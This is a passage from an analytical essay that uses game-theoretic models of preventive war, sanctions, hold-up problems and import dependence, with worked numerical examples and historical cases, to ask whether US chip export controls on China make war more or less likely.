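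Denial can even create a motive for force that did not exist before. If South's chance were going to rise only from 0.30 to 0.45, North would have no reason to attack. If denial cuts South's current chance to 0.20 but leaves the eventual 0.45 unchanged, the comparison becomes 0.34 against 0.30, and North attacks. South is weaker at the start and no stronger later, but denial has given North a temporary advantage that is worth using.

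Whether the controls remove the motive for force or postpone it depends partly on their design. A ban on finished chips weakens China at once, while controls on tools and memory mostly limit what it can make later. Epoch AI's projections for Huawei show something like the dangerous pattern, a period of weakness followed by a steep rise. A memory shortage holds down output in 2028, and on optimistic assumptions output is many times higher in 2030. Nvidia's output will grow too, so China's gain in relative power would be smaller than Huawei's growth suggests, and far less of it would affect the military balance. Even so, Washington should want to avoid producing this pattern.

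Relaxing the controls is difficult too, because chips, unlike most things that states trade for peace, affect future bargaining power. Powell includes bargaining over such things among the commitment problems and gives Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis as an example. A concession makes the other side stronger, which leads to further demands. He shows that such concessions lead to war under the same condition as a rise that nobody chose, when the resulting shift in power is large and rapid. By this standard, selling China a few older chips would be safe, but suddenly ending all controls might not be.

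### Moderate sanctions in the formal literature

McCormack and Pascoe (2017), in *Sanctions and Preventive War*, ask whether economic restrictions can replace preventive war. In their model, power shifts between states and one state can impose sanctions. They find that sanctions can "smooth" shifts that would otherwise lead to war. According to *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, Peace Science Digest's summary for general readers, the sanctions in the model must hurt both countries' economies and move military power towards the state that imposes them.

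According to the summary, weak sanctions fail to change the military balance, while very harsh ones can push the target to arm faster or to attack before the sanctions take effect. Moderate sanctions sharply reduce the chance of war. How harsh a sanction is depends on how much the two countries rely on trade with each other.

The valley roughly illustrates how narrow the moderate range might be. A control that lowers South's ceiling to 0.45 makes peace worth at most 0.657 to North, against 0.60 for war. North will prefer the control to war as long as lost sales and retaliation cost it less than about 5.7% of the valley's yield every year. For a weaker control that lowers the ceiling only to 0.50, that limit falls below 1%.

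McCormack and Pascoe apply their argument to two cases in which states used sanctions to destroy an adversary's military capability. One is the American embargo on Iran during its war with Iraq in the 1980s. The Shah had bought Western weapons, so Iran depended on Western spare parts and, under the embargo, had to use poor replacements. The digest reports that only 12 of Iran's original 500 helicopters still worked at the end of the war, and that Iran received 184 of the 1,500 tanks it had ordered.

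The figures show that denial can cripple an army that relies on the denying country's equipment, but they are weaker evidence that it prevented a war. Iraq was already fighting Iran, so the United States had little need to attack, and nobody knows whether it would have attacked without the embargo. The embargo also did not prevent all fighting between the United States and Iran. In April 1988 the US Navy sank Iranian warships in the Persian Gulf after an Iranian mine damaged an American frigate.

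McCormack and Pascoe also argue that sanctions should be judged against what would have happened without them, because a state may use them to preserve the status quo. A sanctioning state can therefore end up worse off than before without having failed. This is a fair defence of the chip controls against critics who note that China's AI has improved since 2022. But it also makes the controls hard to judge, because supporters can say that any Chinese advance would have been bigger without them. Supporters should have to say in advance what result would count against the controls, such as a rise in China's compute relative to America's.

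Political scientists call military pressure short of war hassling. Schram (2021), in *Hassling*, treats it as a way for states to avoid preventive war, although many people regard it as destabilising. *Hassling as Money Burning* gives one reason. If low-level fighting would continue even after a major war, winning is worth less, and a declining power has less reason to start the major war. Because this waste can prevent a major war, the two states may be better off continuing a wasteful minor conflict than ending it.

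Better tools for holding back a rival do not always help, however. In *When Deterrence Fails*, Schram studies a rising state that does not know how well its rival can hassle it, and so cannot tell how fast it can rise without provoking a response. He finds that improving the rival's ability to hassle can lead to worse outcomes, because the rising state changes its behaviour too. China faces a similar uncertainty over chips, since its leaders know which controls exist today but not which ones Washington could add, as the 2026 rule on foreign data centres showed.

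### How China's response uses up the leverage

Each control gives the target a reason to do without the controlled good, so using the leverage also weakens it. Iran had little time to adapt to the US arms embargo while it was at war in the 1980s. The embargo weakened the army Iran had inherited, but it also pushed Iran towards weapons whose supply the United States could not cut off. Over the following decades Iran developed its own missiles and drones, and in 2022 it was supplying drones to Russia.

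The best-developed game about the chip controls themselves is in Dwayne Woods's *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head* (2024). Woods uses a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower sees the move and chooses its best reply. The United States is the leader and chooses how strict its export controls will be. Woods makes strictness continuous because a choice between "lenient" and "strict" would miss the graduated steps that governments take. He concludes that the United States can use its lead in semiconductors to force difficult trade-offs on China, and he describes the policy as a move from a defensive posture to an offensive one that imposes steep costs.

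It makes sense to treat strictness as a matter of degree because China can replace some of the chips it is denied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China replaces 24% of the missing chips if Washington withholds 30% of the chips China wants, 48% if Washington withholds 60%, and 80% if Washington withholds everything. China then ends up short of 23% of the chips it wants under the loose control, 31% under the middle one and 20% under the complete ban. Beyond some point, tightening a control adds more substitution than denial, so China's overall shortfall shrinks. China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory suggests that the United States has not reached that point yet for AI chips, but it may get closer as Chinese memory makers improve.

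A Stackelberg leader benefits from moving first only if the follower believes that the move will stand. Washington, however, has reversed its policies on worldwide licensing, the H20 and the H200. A Chinese company deciding whether to build its software around Huawei's chips therefore has to guess which rules will last. An unreliable supplier may give it almost as much reason to switch as a strict one. The controls then encourage China to replace American chips without giving Washington the full benefit of denying them.

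Woods also argues that the United States must have enough influence over its allies to win their cooperation, but not so much that they feel trapped in a policy that harms their interests. He cites Robert Jervis's work on misperception because governments may misjudge the security benefits of such alliances. Woods says more than McCormack and Pascoe about how to apply pressure and less about whether it makes war less likely. A control could be the best move in his game even if, in theirs, it did not reduce North's motive to attack.

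*Hard Then, Harder Now* recalls Jake Sullivan's description of the Biden administration's approach as a "high fence around a small yard", meaning strict controls on a few military technologies and ordinary trade in everything else. This is close to McCormack and Pascoe's idea of moderation. But the controls have tended to expand, from Huawei to whole categories of chips, then to tools, memory, subsidiaries and rented computing. Each expansion makes sense as a way to close a gap in the previous one, and nobody in this process is responsible for deciding when the sanctions have become too severe.

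American leverage may also be weaker than it looks. Dallas (2024), in a study for the Wilson Center, argues that a large American market share in design software and equipment is a poor measure of coercive power. A chokepoint works only if it sits on a single line of supply and if China needs the final product to reach its strategic goals. DeepSeek did well with fewer chips, which is one reason to doubt the second condition. Dallas warns that judging leverage by market share could make policymakers overconfident.

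China also has leverage. In autumn 2025 the two governments suspended their newest controls on subsidiaries and rare earths for a year, but Camba (2026) observes that the pause did not change the fundamentals. Each side had exposed the other's vulnerabilities, which gave both a reason to fix them before the next round.

### What the delay is used for

If denial only postpones South's jump, whether war comes depends on what North and South do in the meantime. In the valley, raising the cost of war to 0.15 for each side is enough to prevent war. If only one side's cost rises, it has to almost double, to about 0.19.

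North could make war more damaging for South by strengthening its defences and alliances, and South would then have less to gain by threatening war after the jump. South could likewise make an attack more damaging for North. China is already doing this by expanding its nuclear arsenal, which American officials usually list among their worries but which makes an American preventive attack less attractive. On this view, chip denial will be useful partly because the delay gives China time to build more missiles.

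If an American president already thinks a war between nuclear powers would be too destructive to be worth fighting, whatever happens to the balance of power, there is no motive for force that chip denial could remove. The controls would then guard against the possibility that AI undermines nuclear deterrence, or against a smaller war, perhaps over Taiwan, in which neither side expects nuclear use.

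Denial can also reduce the economic damage a war would do, because countries that trade less have less to lose by fighting. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2026) estimate this effect for Russia and Ukraine in *Can sanctions deter wars?*, using a model that combines trade, diplomacy and war. They find that when Ukraine reduced its trade with Russia after the 2014 annexation of Crimea, it became less exposed to the economic damage of a war, but conflict became more likely. The same logic applies to the United States and China, but the estimated probabilities do not transfer directly because the model was fitted to a single pair of countries, one far stronger than the other.

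A small drop in the cost of war can be enough to make North attack. If denial lowers South's ceiling to 0.50, peace just holds, at 0.392 against 0.40. But if the accompanying loss of trade reduces the cost of war from 0.10 to 0.08 for each side, the comparison becomes 0.41 against 0.38 and North attacks. Chips are only a small part of trade between the United States and China, so a narrow control should reduce the cost of war only slightly. A broad technological separation, combined with tariffs and rare earth controls, could reduce it substantially.

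A government cannot threaten to impose a sanction that is already in force. If China could buy any chip it wanted today, Washington could warn that an attack on Taiwan would end the supply. After four years of controls, China has already lost most of that supply. Supporters of limited sales could use this argument for selling the H200, though officials have mostly defended the sales on commercial grounds.

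### If AI changes everything during the delay

All these numbers depend on knowing when the power shift will come. The ICLE, an American law and economics think tank, argues that the central questions in the debate over chip exports are how quickly transformative AI will develop and how many chips China will be able to make by then. The value of a delay depends heavily on the answers.

Suppose South's expected jump in power comes from AI, and whichever side is ahead when the breakthrough arrives can lock in its advantage. If the breakthrough has a 10% chance of arriving each year, a ten-year delay gives a 65% chance that it arrives while South is still behind, and a four-year delay gives a 34% chance. At 20% a year, the figures are 89% and 59%. If the breakthrough comes during the delay, South never gets its jump, so the delay permanently lowers its future power. People who expect transformative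 AI soon therefore see much more value in short delays than people who expect it in the 2040s.

However, an early lead in AI may not be permanent. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider an American government project to develop advanced AI first and control it worldwide. They list keeping the lead, avoiding war and turning better AI into a decisive advantage over other states as separate challenges, and think some of them look very difficult. They rate the risk of war as high for this project and low for an internationally agreed halt. These ratings are their own judgement, and they favour the halt, but they are right to treat a decisive advantage as a separate challenge, because a country can be years ahead in AI and still be unable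 to disarm its rival.

A failed lock-in could be more dangerous than no lead. Suppose AI gives North a temporary monopoly that cuts South's chance of winning from 0.30 to 0.05, and South will recover to 0.30 next year when it builds similar systems. North compares 0.196 with 0.15 and attacks, even though South would only be regaining its earlier position. If the monopoly had cut South's chance only to 0.10, North would compare 0.196 with 0.20 and hold back. This is the logic behind Burdette and Demelash's finding about AGI monopolies. Chip denial probably makes an American monopoly longer and deeper, so it could create the American temptation to attack that it was supposed to prevent.

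If AI transforms power only after China has its own advanced lithography and memory, the United States will have used its leverage too early, and China will have a chip industry that Washington cannot cut off in the years that matter most. Barnett and Scher expect AI smarter than the smartest humans perhaps in the 2020s or 2030s, while Epoch AI's forecast of a continuing lag in Chinese chips extends only to about 2030. The controls therefore cover only the earliest plausible dates well.

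Shorter timelines strengthen the case for denial but also make it more dangerous. The belief that a few years' delay will settle the contest gives officials in Washington the strongest reason to impose one and officials in Beijing the strongest reason to think that waiting is hopeless.

### A substitute for war or a first step towards one

If denial is a substitute for war, tightening it should make the controlling state less interested in force, and force should follow mainly where denial has failed. If denial is a first step toward war, it should make force more likely even when it works, because it hardens hostility, cuts trade and uses up the milder options. Some historical cases seem to support each view.

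The Cold War controls on exports to the Soviet bloc lasted forty-five years without a war between the superpowers. American officials discussed preventive attacks on the Soviet Union around 1950, when the controls were new, and lost interest later. This fits the substitute view, but the growth of the Soviet nuclear arsenal explains it at least as well. A lag of a few years in Soviet electronics is unlikely to have kept Washington from attacking.

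Iraq is a more troubling case because the United States and its allies invaded in 2003 even though denial had worked. The United Nations imposed sanctions after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, and weapons inspectors destroyed much of Iraq's remaining arsenal. By 2003 Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme. The invasion went ahead partly because supporters of the war argued that sanctions were failing. A control removes the motive for force only if the controlling government can see that it has worked. Estimates of the compute China rents abroad vary so widely that an anxious American government could find support for almost any fear.

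Iran's nuclear programme looks like a case in which denial postponed the use of force. The United States and its partners used sanctions, export controls and sabotage to slow the programme for two decades, and the 2015 agreement limited it for a few years. The United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran expanded uranium enrichment, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities. Denial brought many years of relative peace, but it also left the decision to later governments that chose force. The delay might have ended differently if the agreement had survived, so what the two sides did with the time mattered more than the denial itself.

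Counting such cases cannot settle the question, because governments restrict trade most with the rivals they already fear. Di Lonardo and Tyson, in *Deterrence and Preventive Sanctions*, call the resulting selection problems an insurmountable challenge for research on whether sanctions work. Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, argues that states that expect frequent conflict with a rival are more willing to impose sanctions on it, but a rival that also expects conflict is less willing to concede, because it fears that concessions will weaken it in later disputes. If sanctions often precede wars, the shared expectation of conflict may have caused both.

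Some wars follow sanctions by design. The United Nations Charter lets the Security Council use economic measures first and military force if it considers those measures inadequate. Chip denial has no such sequence. It makes no demand that China could refuse, and its failure would not automatically trigger anything. American officials would gradually notice that the controls had stopped working.

The first-step view is most plausible in the period after that. Sabotage would become more attractive, though an invasion or a large bombing campaign against a nuclear-armed China would remain as unattractive as before. If Chinese companies learn to make advanced memory and lithography machines, Washington will have fewer goods to withhold, and a cyberattack on the factories would be one of the few remaining ways to slow them. An official who had argued for ten years that China must not have these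 machines would find it hard to explain why the United States should now let it keep them.

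## Why the denied state may choose war

In the valley example, South has no reason to start a war, because it can expect 0.20 of the valley's value if it fights now and at least 0.49 if it waits a year. By this logic, a rising state should avoid war until it is strong, and the declining state should be the one that attacks. But Organski, the founder of power transition theory, observed in 1968 that although dominant states had often bullied their neighbours, the role of starting the major wars of the twentieth century had fallen "almost without exception to the weaker side".

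Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, quote this remark and add figures for the Second World War. Germany's economy was 43% as large as America's in 1938, up from 31% in 1929. Japan's was 23% as large in 1940, up from 15%. Both countries were weaker than the United States and gaining on it, yet Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941 and Germany declared war on the United States four days later. The figures slightly overstate their rise, because the American economy barely grew in the 1930s. Organski's rule also depends on which states are compared. In 1914, for example, Germany was the weaker side only when compared with the whole coalition it ended up fighting. Still, a theory in which rising states always wait does not easily explain why Japan and Germany went to war with the United States in 1941.

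Some explanations of why a weaker state attacks focus on the fighting. John Mearsheimer argued that it attacks when it has found a clever plan for a quick victory. Stephen Van Evera thought it might attack when attacking is easier than defending and there is resource-rich land to take. Monteiro and Debs reply that weakness hurts a state in peace as well as in war, because a weak state has little to threaten others with. A good explanation has to show why weakness would hurt the state more in peace than in war.

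### Fear of losing trade

Liberals expect trade to keep the peace because trading partners have more to lose from war. Realists, who think states compete for security because no higher authority protects them, answer that a state that depends on imports is vulnerable and may try to seize what it needs. Considerable evidence supports each side, according to Jack Snyder's review essay *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*. Copeland tried to settle the argument in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) with his trade expectations theory. He thinks the current level of trade matters less than whether leaders expect to keep access to the goods and markets they depend on. If two countries import equal amounts of oil, one may stay peaceful because it trusts its suppliers while the other considers force because it expects them to stop selling.

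Copeland gives the example of a state that would produce 100 a year without trade. Trade raises this to 110, but the state has to specialise to trade, so if its partners later cut it off, it falls to 85. Suppose that war would be worth 90 a year to this state, allowing for the damage and the chance of defeat. The state prefers peace if it is sure that trade will continue, and also if it thinks there is an even chance of a cut-off, since peace is then worth 97.5 on average. War looks better only once it thinks a cut-off is more than 80% likely. A state that had never traded would have 100 for certain and would not fight, so in this example trade brings both the extra income and the possible motive for war.

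Fear of a cut-off can also cause one. A dependent state may build a navy or take over neighbouring territory to protect its supplies, and its suppliers may then see it as an aggressor and restrict trade further. Copeland (2022), in *When Trade Leads to War*, wrote that China's leaders face this dilemma, because their foreign policy has to be mild enough to keep their trading partners' trust and strong enough to deter those partners from cutting them off. He advised Washington to assure Beijing that China would keep receiving chips from Taiwan, even if it could not have the machines for making them. He published this in August 2022, about six weeks before the first American controls withheld both the machines and the best chips.

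A state with economic leverage sometimes worries about losing it. Copeland thinks Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 mainly for political and military reasons, but that gas contributed. The European Union bought about 40% of its gas from Russia. In 2010 prospectors found a huge field in eastern Ukraine, and if Western companies had developed it, Ukraine could have stopped relying on Russian gas and sold its own. Russia's leverage was at its height and likely to shrink. American leverage over chips could shrink in the same way, though Washington has much milder ways to respond.

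One criticism of Copeland's book, raised by Patrick Shea in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), is that the state in the example need not stay at 85. Over time it could rebuild the industries it gave up and return to 100, so it would lose 25 a year at first but only 10 a year in the long run. If war is worth 90, patient leaders would accept a few bad years rather than attack. China's response to the chip controls so far looks much like this, since it has spent heavily on replacing what it cannot buy. The theory would then predict danger mainly if China's leaders thought the replacements would arrive too late to matter.

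Benjamin Fordham objects to Copeland's evidence. Copeland studied forty episodes between 1790 and 1991 and concluded that 86.7% of them support his theory, but every episode was a war or crisis or led up to one. Fordham's example of what this leaves out is relations between the United States and Britain after their 1895–96 dispute over Venezuela's border, which stayed calm. A sample like this can show that leaders who went to war worried about trade, but not how often leaders worry about trade and stay at peace, which is needed to judge the risk with China.

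The largest gap in Copeland's theory is that it does not explain why the two sides would fight a costly war instead of making a deal. If a supplier and its customer can both see that a cut-off will lead to war, the supplier should offer to keep selling in return for some concession, which would leave both better off. The theory needs a reason why the customer would not believe this offer. Monteiro and Debs criticize studies like Copeland's for not tracing trade expectations back to objective features of the international system, which their own model tries to do.

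### When peace wastes more than war

A state faces what economists call a hold-up problem when it invests too little because a stronger state can later seize or block the gains. The same problem arises when a small company considers building a special machine to make parts for a single car maker. Once the machine is in place, the car maker can insist on a lower price because the company has nobody else to sell to. A company that expects this builds a smaller machine.

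The stronger state in the model is a hegemon, which dominates the international economy and can use tariffs, sanctions or its control of raw materials to take part of what a weaker challenger produces. It cannot credibly promise to restrain itself. North can play the hegemon and South the challenger. In each period they move in this order:

1. South invests, and the investment produces some output.
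2. North offers South a share of the output or declares war.
3. South accepts the offer or goes to war.
4. If South has accepted, North can still extract a further payment, up to some maximum.

South must invest before it knows how much of the output it will keep. If there is a war, the winner takes all of that period's output, then invests as it likes and keeps all the output in every later period. War also causes losses for both sides in every period from then on.

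South will accept any offer that is as good as fighting, and North has no reason to offer more. South therefore keeps a share p of its output, minus its cost of fighting, where p is its chance of winning a war. If p is 0.35, an investment that adds 1 to output adds only 0.35 to what South keeps. So South invests much less than it would if it kept all its output.

The size of the loss depends on how output responds to investment. Suppose output is π = I^0.3, where I is the amount invested, and each unit of investment costs k = 0.3. A state that kept all its output would invest until another unit added only 0.3 to output, which is at I = 1. It would produce 1 and spend 0.3, leaving a surplus of 0.70. South keeps only the share p of its output, so it stops at I = p^(1/0.7).

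| South's chance of winning (p) | Investment | Output | Surplus | Surplus lost | North's part | South's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Keeps everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

The last two columns ignore the cost of war, which shifts a little more to North. They show why North would rather face a weak South, even though the two countries together produce less when South is weak. If South's chance of winning rose from 0.35 to 0.60, South would gain 0.18 a year and North would lose 0.09. South could compensate North for letting it grow and still be better off, but it can't commit to doing so once it is stronger.

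War gives South a way out. If it wins, it can invest fully and keep 0.70 a year, and a 35% chance of that is worth 0.245, compared with 0.156 in peace. South's cost of fighting reduces both figures equally, because North knows the cost and offers South that much less in peace. North could still pay South to stay at peace, and Monteiro and Debs put no limit on the payment. But if peace wastes more than war does, no payment can satisfy both sides. Their condition for war in a game without a fixed end is

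**δ × (ideal surplus − surplus in peace) > cC + cH**,

where cC and cH are the yearly costs of war to the challenger and the hegemon. Suppose both states expect a war sooner or later. Delaying it by a year saves them one year of war costs but adds another year in which South invests too little. If the second loss is bigger, there is no point in waiting.

When δ is close to 1, war therefore requires combined yearly costs below about 0.13 if South's chance of winning is 0.35, and below about 0.04 if it is 0.60. These limits are half as high in a two-period version, because the states bear the costs of war in both periods but suffer from underinvestment in only one.

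These limits are fairly strict. They are about 18% and 6% of the ideal surplus, and the valley example assumed that war would destroy 20% of the prize, which is enough to keep the peace in both cases. The limits rise if output depends more on investment. If output were I^0.5 and each unit of investment cost 0.5, peace at p = 0.60 would waste 16% of the ideal surplus instead of 6%. AI may be closer to this example, because a company must spend heavily on chips before it earns anything from them.

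South's weakness causes this war, whether its power is rising or falling. If South's chance of winning were about to rise from 0.35 to 0.45, it would still lose 0.09 a year to underinvestment after the rise, and it would go to war before the rise if its losses from fighting were small enough. Waiting until it was stronger would make little sense, because North would then have to offer better terms and South would have less reason to fight. In the standard model, by contrast, the size of the prize never changes, so peace wastes nothing and only a shift in power can cause a war.

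Monteiro and Debs's model only partly answers Organski, however. When no deal can satisfy both states, either may declare war, so the model can explain why a weak and rising state would be willing to fight but not why the weaker side should nearly always start the war.

### Institutions that restrain the hegemon, or help it

In the simplest version, the further payment that North can extract in step 4 makes no difference, because South holds out for an offer that covers it in advance. The payment matters when South's military strength depends on how much it was able to consume the year before, because North can then keep South weak by taking more from it. North does this out of fear of a stronger South, and South goes to war because it fears it cannot grow stronger.

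Patient states may still reach an efficient peace, but only if squeezing South cannot change the military balance much. For example, if one round of squeezing would cut South's chance of winning from 0.60 to 0.50, North would gain 10% of the ideal surplus of 0.70, or 0.07. Peace could last only if the combined yearly costs of war were at least 0.07.

Monteiro and Debs assume that two things limit how far North can hold back South's growth. The first is South's sphere of influence, which gives it resources that North cannot reach. They think this helps to explain why the United States overtook Britain peacefully, since it already dominated trade in the Americas. The second is trade institutions, such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), that discourage states from singling out one member. The Cold War also fits their account quite well, because the two blocs traded so little that neither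 could do much to slow the other's growth.

But according to a footnote in their paper, institutions could make the hold-up problem worse if they make it easier for the hegemon to organise the exclusion of a particular state. The paper leaves this case for later work, noting that it would go against the usual view of trade institutions. The chip controls look like an example. The better the United States, the Netherlands and Japan coordinate, the more completely they can block China's investment in advanced computing, and the less China gains from being able to trade with any one of them.

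Monteiro and Debs were optimistic about the United States and China in 2018 because they thought nuclear weapons had made war very destructive, and that Washington would face serious consequences for restricting China's access to markets because China belonged to the WTO. The second point has not held up well. China complained to the WTO about the chip controls in December 2022, and the United States has expanded them since. Washington maintains that the WTO should not rule on security measures.

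Monteiro and Debs's account of Germany shows how hard it is to isolate the hold-up problem in history. American investors lent Germany 27 billion marks between 1921 and 1931, more than the 19.1 billion it paid in reparations for the First World War. The loans stopped when the American credit market tightened in late 1928 and then crashed, and by early 1933 a third of Germany's workers were unemployed. The Nazis blamed dependence on foreigners. In April 1939 Roosevelt offered to discuss freer trade if Hitler would promise not to attack a list of more than thirty countries, but Monteiro and Debs point out that nothing could have bound the United States to such an offer.

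Even a binding American promise probably would not have satisfied Hitler. He wanted to conquer eastern Europe and destroy its population, and most American pressure came in response to German expansion. Monteiro and Debs accept that economic motives were only one cause among several. Germany's experience better supports the narrower claim that dependence on a foreign supplier can make it easier to win domestic support for conquest.

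### Import dependence and blockade

Bonfatti and O'Rourke, in *Growth, Import Dependence, and War*, return to a fixed prize like the valley but change what happens once a war has begun. In their model, an industrial leader faces a follower that is catching up. As the follower industrialises, its people and army need more imported raw materials, which the leader may be able to blockade in wartime. A third country sells the raw materials and makes no decisions of its own.

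Their first proposition covers a leader that cannot blockade. If the cost of war is low enough, the follower never starts one, but the leader may start a preventive war if the follower is catching up quickly. The follower's chance of winning equals its share of the two economies combined. The leader attacks if the follower's current share is smaller than the square of its future share, after a small adjustment for growth and discounting. A follower half the leader's size has a share of one third, so it would have to grow to about 1.4 times the leader's size in a single step to provoke an attack. Ordinary growth falls far short of that threshold, which is high partly because the leader can collect concessions while it is still ahead.

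Their second proposition covers the case where the leader can blockade the follower, and here either state may start the war. The follower can only build as large an army as its own raw materials allow, though a larger industry makes each tonne go further. Its chance of winning is proportional to the square root of the product of its industry, relative to the leader's, and its home supply of materials. If its relative industry grows by half while its home supply falls by half, its chance of winning falls by about 13%, for example from 0.30 to 0.26. The follower is then getting richer but weaker, so it may decide to fight before it weakens further.

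A blockade also hurts consumers. As the follower's economy comes to depend more on imports, a future war would hurt it more than a war today. This can push it to attack early even if its chance of winning stays the same or improves. But the leader is still the likely attacker if the follower is catching up so fast that its growing industry far outweighs its lack of materials.

This argument keeps the logic of preventive war but changes which state should worry about decline. A follower's factories and growth rates can make it look like the rising power while its military prospects are getting worse. The argument also avoids a difficulty in Copeland's theory, because it doesn't depend on guessing whether the leader will turn hostile. If the two were at war, the leader would cut off the follower's supply if it could.

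### Taking the materials from someone else

Richard Maass, in a review of Copeland's book, noted that most of the wars it covers grew out of competition between great powers for control of other regions, such as Manchuria or the Middle East, rather than out of one power cutting off another's trade. In Bonfatti and O'Rourke's model, a blockade would produce this pattern because the follower can invade the country with the raw materials, after which the leader can no longer cut off the supply.

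The authors assume that the invasion costs almost nothing and always succeeds. It may then have any of three effects on relations with the leader:

- If the follower is growing slowly, its new supplies remove its reason to attack the leader, and the two stay at peace.
- If the follower is growing quickly and did not depend much on imports, the invasion can provoke an attack by the leader that would not otherwise have happened.
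- If the follower is growing quickly and also becoming much more dependent on imports, it would have attacked the leader anyway. The invasion removes its motive, but now the leader attacks.

In the last case, a historian who looked only at who struck first would blame the leader, although the conflict began with the follower's fear of a blockade. If the follower can seize only some of the materials it needs, it may invade the third country first and the leader later.

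Germany is again a partial example. From 1934 its government tried to replace imports with domestic production, and in 1937 Hitler told his commanders that states dependent on foreign trade were militarily weak because Britain dominated the sea routes. He wanted nearby land that could supply food and raw materials. In 1940, after his 1939 pact with Stalin, the Soviet Union supplied 74% of Germany's imported phosphates and 34% of its imported oil. Germany invaded the Soviet Union the next year. Buying the materials had worked, but it left Germany dependent on a government it regarded as an enemy.

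Conquest usually uses up a lot of resources, and Bonfatti and O'Rourke acknowledge that Japan's war in China increased its need for Western imports. The model also applies poorly to goods that depend on skilled work. An army can occupy an oil field and pump oil, but a chip factory needs its engineers, its foreign suppliers and constant maintenance, so a state that seized one might gain very little.

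### When the leader should give up its blockade

The ability to blockade gives the leader an advantage in war, but the follower's fear of a blockade can cause the war. Bonfatti and O'Rourke find that the leader may therefore do better to give up that ability. In the valley, suppose South's chance of winning a war will fall from 0.50 to 0.20 next year because it increasingly depends on imports that North could block. As in the earlier case with these odds, South does better to attack now, and each side expects 0.40 of the prize from the war.

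Now suppose North gives up its power to blockade, and South's chance of winning settles at 0.55. Neither side expects to grow weaker, so they can make a deal. North can offer South 0.45, the least South would accept, and keep 0.55. Giving up the blockade weakens North but leaves it better off, because it avoids a war.

The same decision would be a mistake if South is also growing fast. If South's chance of winning would rise from 0.55 to 0.80 without the threat of blockade, North would prefer to attack before the rise (0.686 against 0.65 in the condition for war), and it would have to fight without the blockade it had just given up. This is why Bonfatti and O'Rourke think Britain could never have given up its naval supremacy to calm Germany before 1914. Germany had good reason to worry, since about three quarters of its imports of food and raw materials came by sea, but its economy was growing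 too quickly for Britain to give up the power to cut them off.

The counterpart for chips would be to let China buy the machines it needs to make its own chips, since a machine already in a Chinese factory is hard to take back. Whether this would help or hurt depends on which of the two fears is stronger. An American government that fears being overtaken will not allow the sales, even if it accepts that China's dependence is a source of danger.

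### Does freezing a rival make peace safer?

In the bargaining model, lowering South's ceiling from 0.45 to 0.35 prevented no additional wars. In Monteiro and Debs's model, it would make peace harder to keep. The surplus that South loses each year would rise from 0.09 to 0.13, so the cost of war would have to be about half again as high to prevent fighting. South would also be left with 0.16 a year instead of 0.22. The two models assume different kinds of prize, so one cannot simply add their results together, but both give North a reason to stop well short of the largest lead it could get.

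Bonfatti and O'Rourke's model provides a different argument against freezing a rival. Suppose the follower, South, is going to lose half its home supply of materials. If its industry grows to 2.5 times its present size relative to North's, its chance of winning a war under blockade rises by about 12%. If denial limits that growth to 1.5 times, its chance falls by 13%. North then no longer has to fear being overtaken, but South has a reason to attack before its chance falls. In the model, when the follower catches up too slowly to offset its growing dependence on imported materials, the outcome is either peace or a war that the follower wants.

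In Copeland's theory, the freeze can be dangerous even before it has any economic effect, because the danger depends on whether leaders expect it to last and spread to other goods. A control on one kind of chip would do little to worsen China's expectations if China expected it to be the last, but controls that grow each year may worsen them even if each addition is small.

However, all three theories concern a state whose whole economy is at risk, and the United States has withheld only a narrow set of goods from China. If the hold-up problem affects a tenth of an economy and wastes 18% of the surplus there, it wastes less than 2% of the whole. China still exports around the world, can still import most of what it needs, and has kept growing. For chip denial to create a serious motive for war, China's leaders would have to believe either that AI will determine growth in the rest of the economy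 or that the chip controls are the start of a general cut-off. Neither belief would be absurd, and American officials have encouraged the first by describing AI as the key to lasting dominance.

Denial also differs from a blockade in timing. Bonfatti and O'Rourke assume that the leader blocks trade only during a war, whereas chip controls already apply in peacetime. China has already lost access to the controlled chips, so it has less left to lose in a future war. Its fear of future losses depends more on the goods it still imports that Washington could add to the controls.

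### What nuclear-scale costs change

In Copeland's example, a state that expects a cut-off fights if war is worth more than 85 a year. If war would probably become nuclear, it might be worth close to nothing, in which case no loss of trade could make it attractive. Copeland puts more weight on economic deterrence. He thinks sanctions on the scale of those against Russia would devastate China and that Beijing knows this.

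The same costs nearly rule out war in Monteiro and Debs's model. Even if peace became so wasteful that South's economy produced no surplus, the two states would prefer war only if its combined cost to them were less than 0.70 a year. A nuclear war would cost far more.

A war that might or might not escalate is harder to rule out. Suppose a limited war would cost the two sides 0.03 a year and a nuclear one 1.40, which is the whole surplus of two ideal economies. If South's chance of winning is 0.60, an escalation risk of just under 1% is enough to make peace the better choice, but if its chance is 0.35, the risk has to be about 7%. The more tightly North has squeezed South, the higher the escalation risk needed to keep the peace. This rough calculation treats escalation purely as a cost, but it points to a weakness in the view that nuclear weapons make denial safe. They make it safer, but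 part of their deterrent effect offsets the extra motive for war that denial creates.

Bonfatti and O'Rourke's results depend even more on a low cost of fighting, because they derive their propositions for wars whose net cost is close to zero. In the example above, a fall in South's chance of winning from 0.30 to 0.26 is enough for war if fighting costs nothing (0.725 against 0.70). With costs of 0.10 each, the comparison is 0.627 against 0.80, and South stays at peace. Nuclear weapons would make that gap much wider. Bonfatti and O'Rourke name them as one obvious reason why the Soviet Union never attacked the West, even after it had begun to import food.

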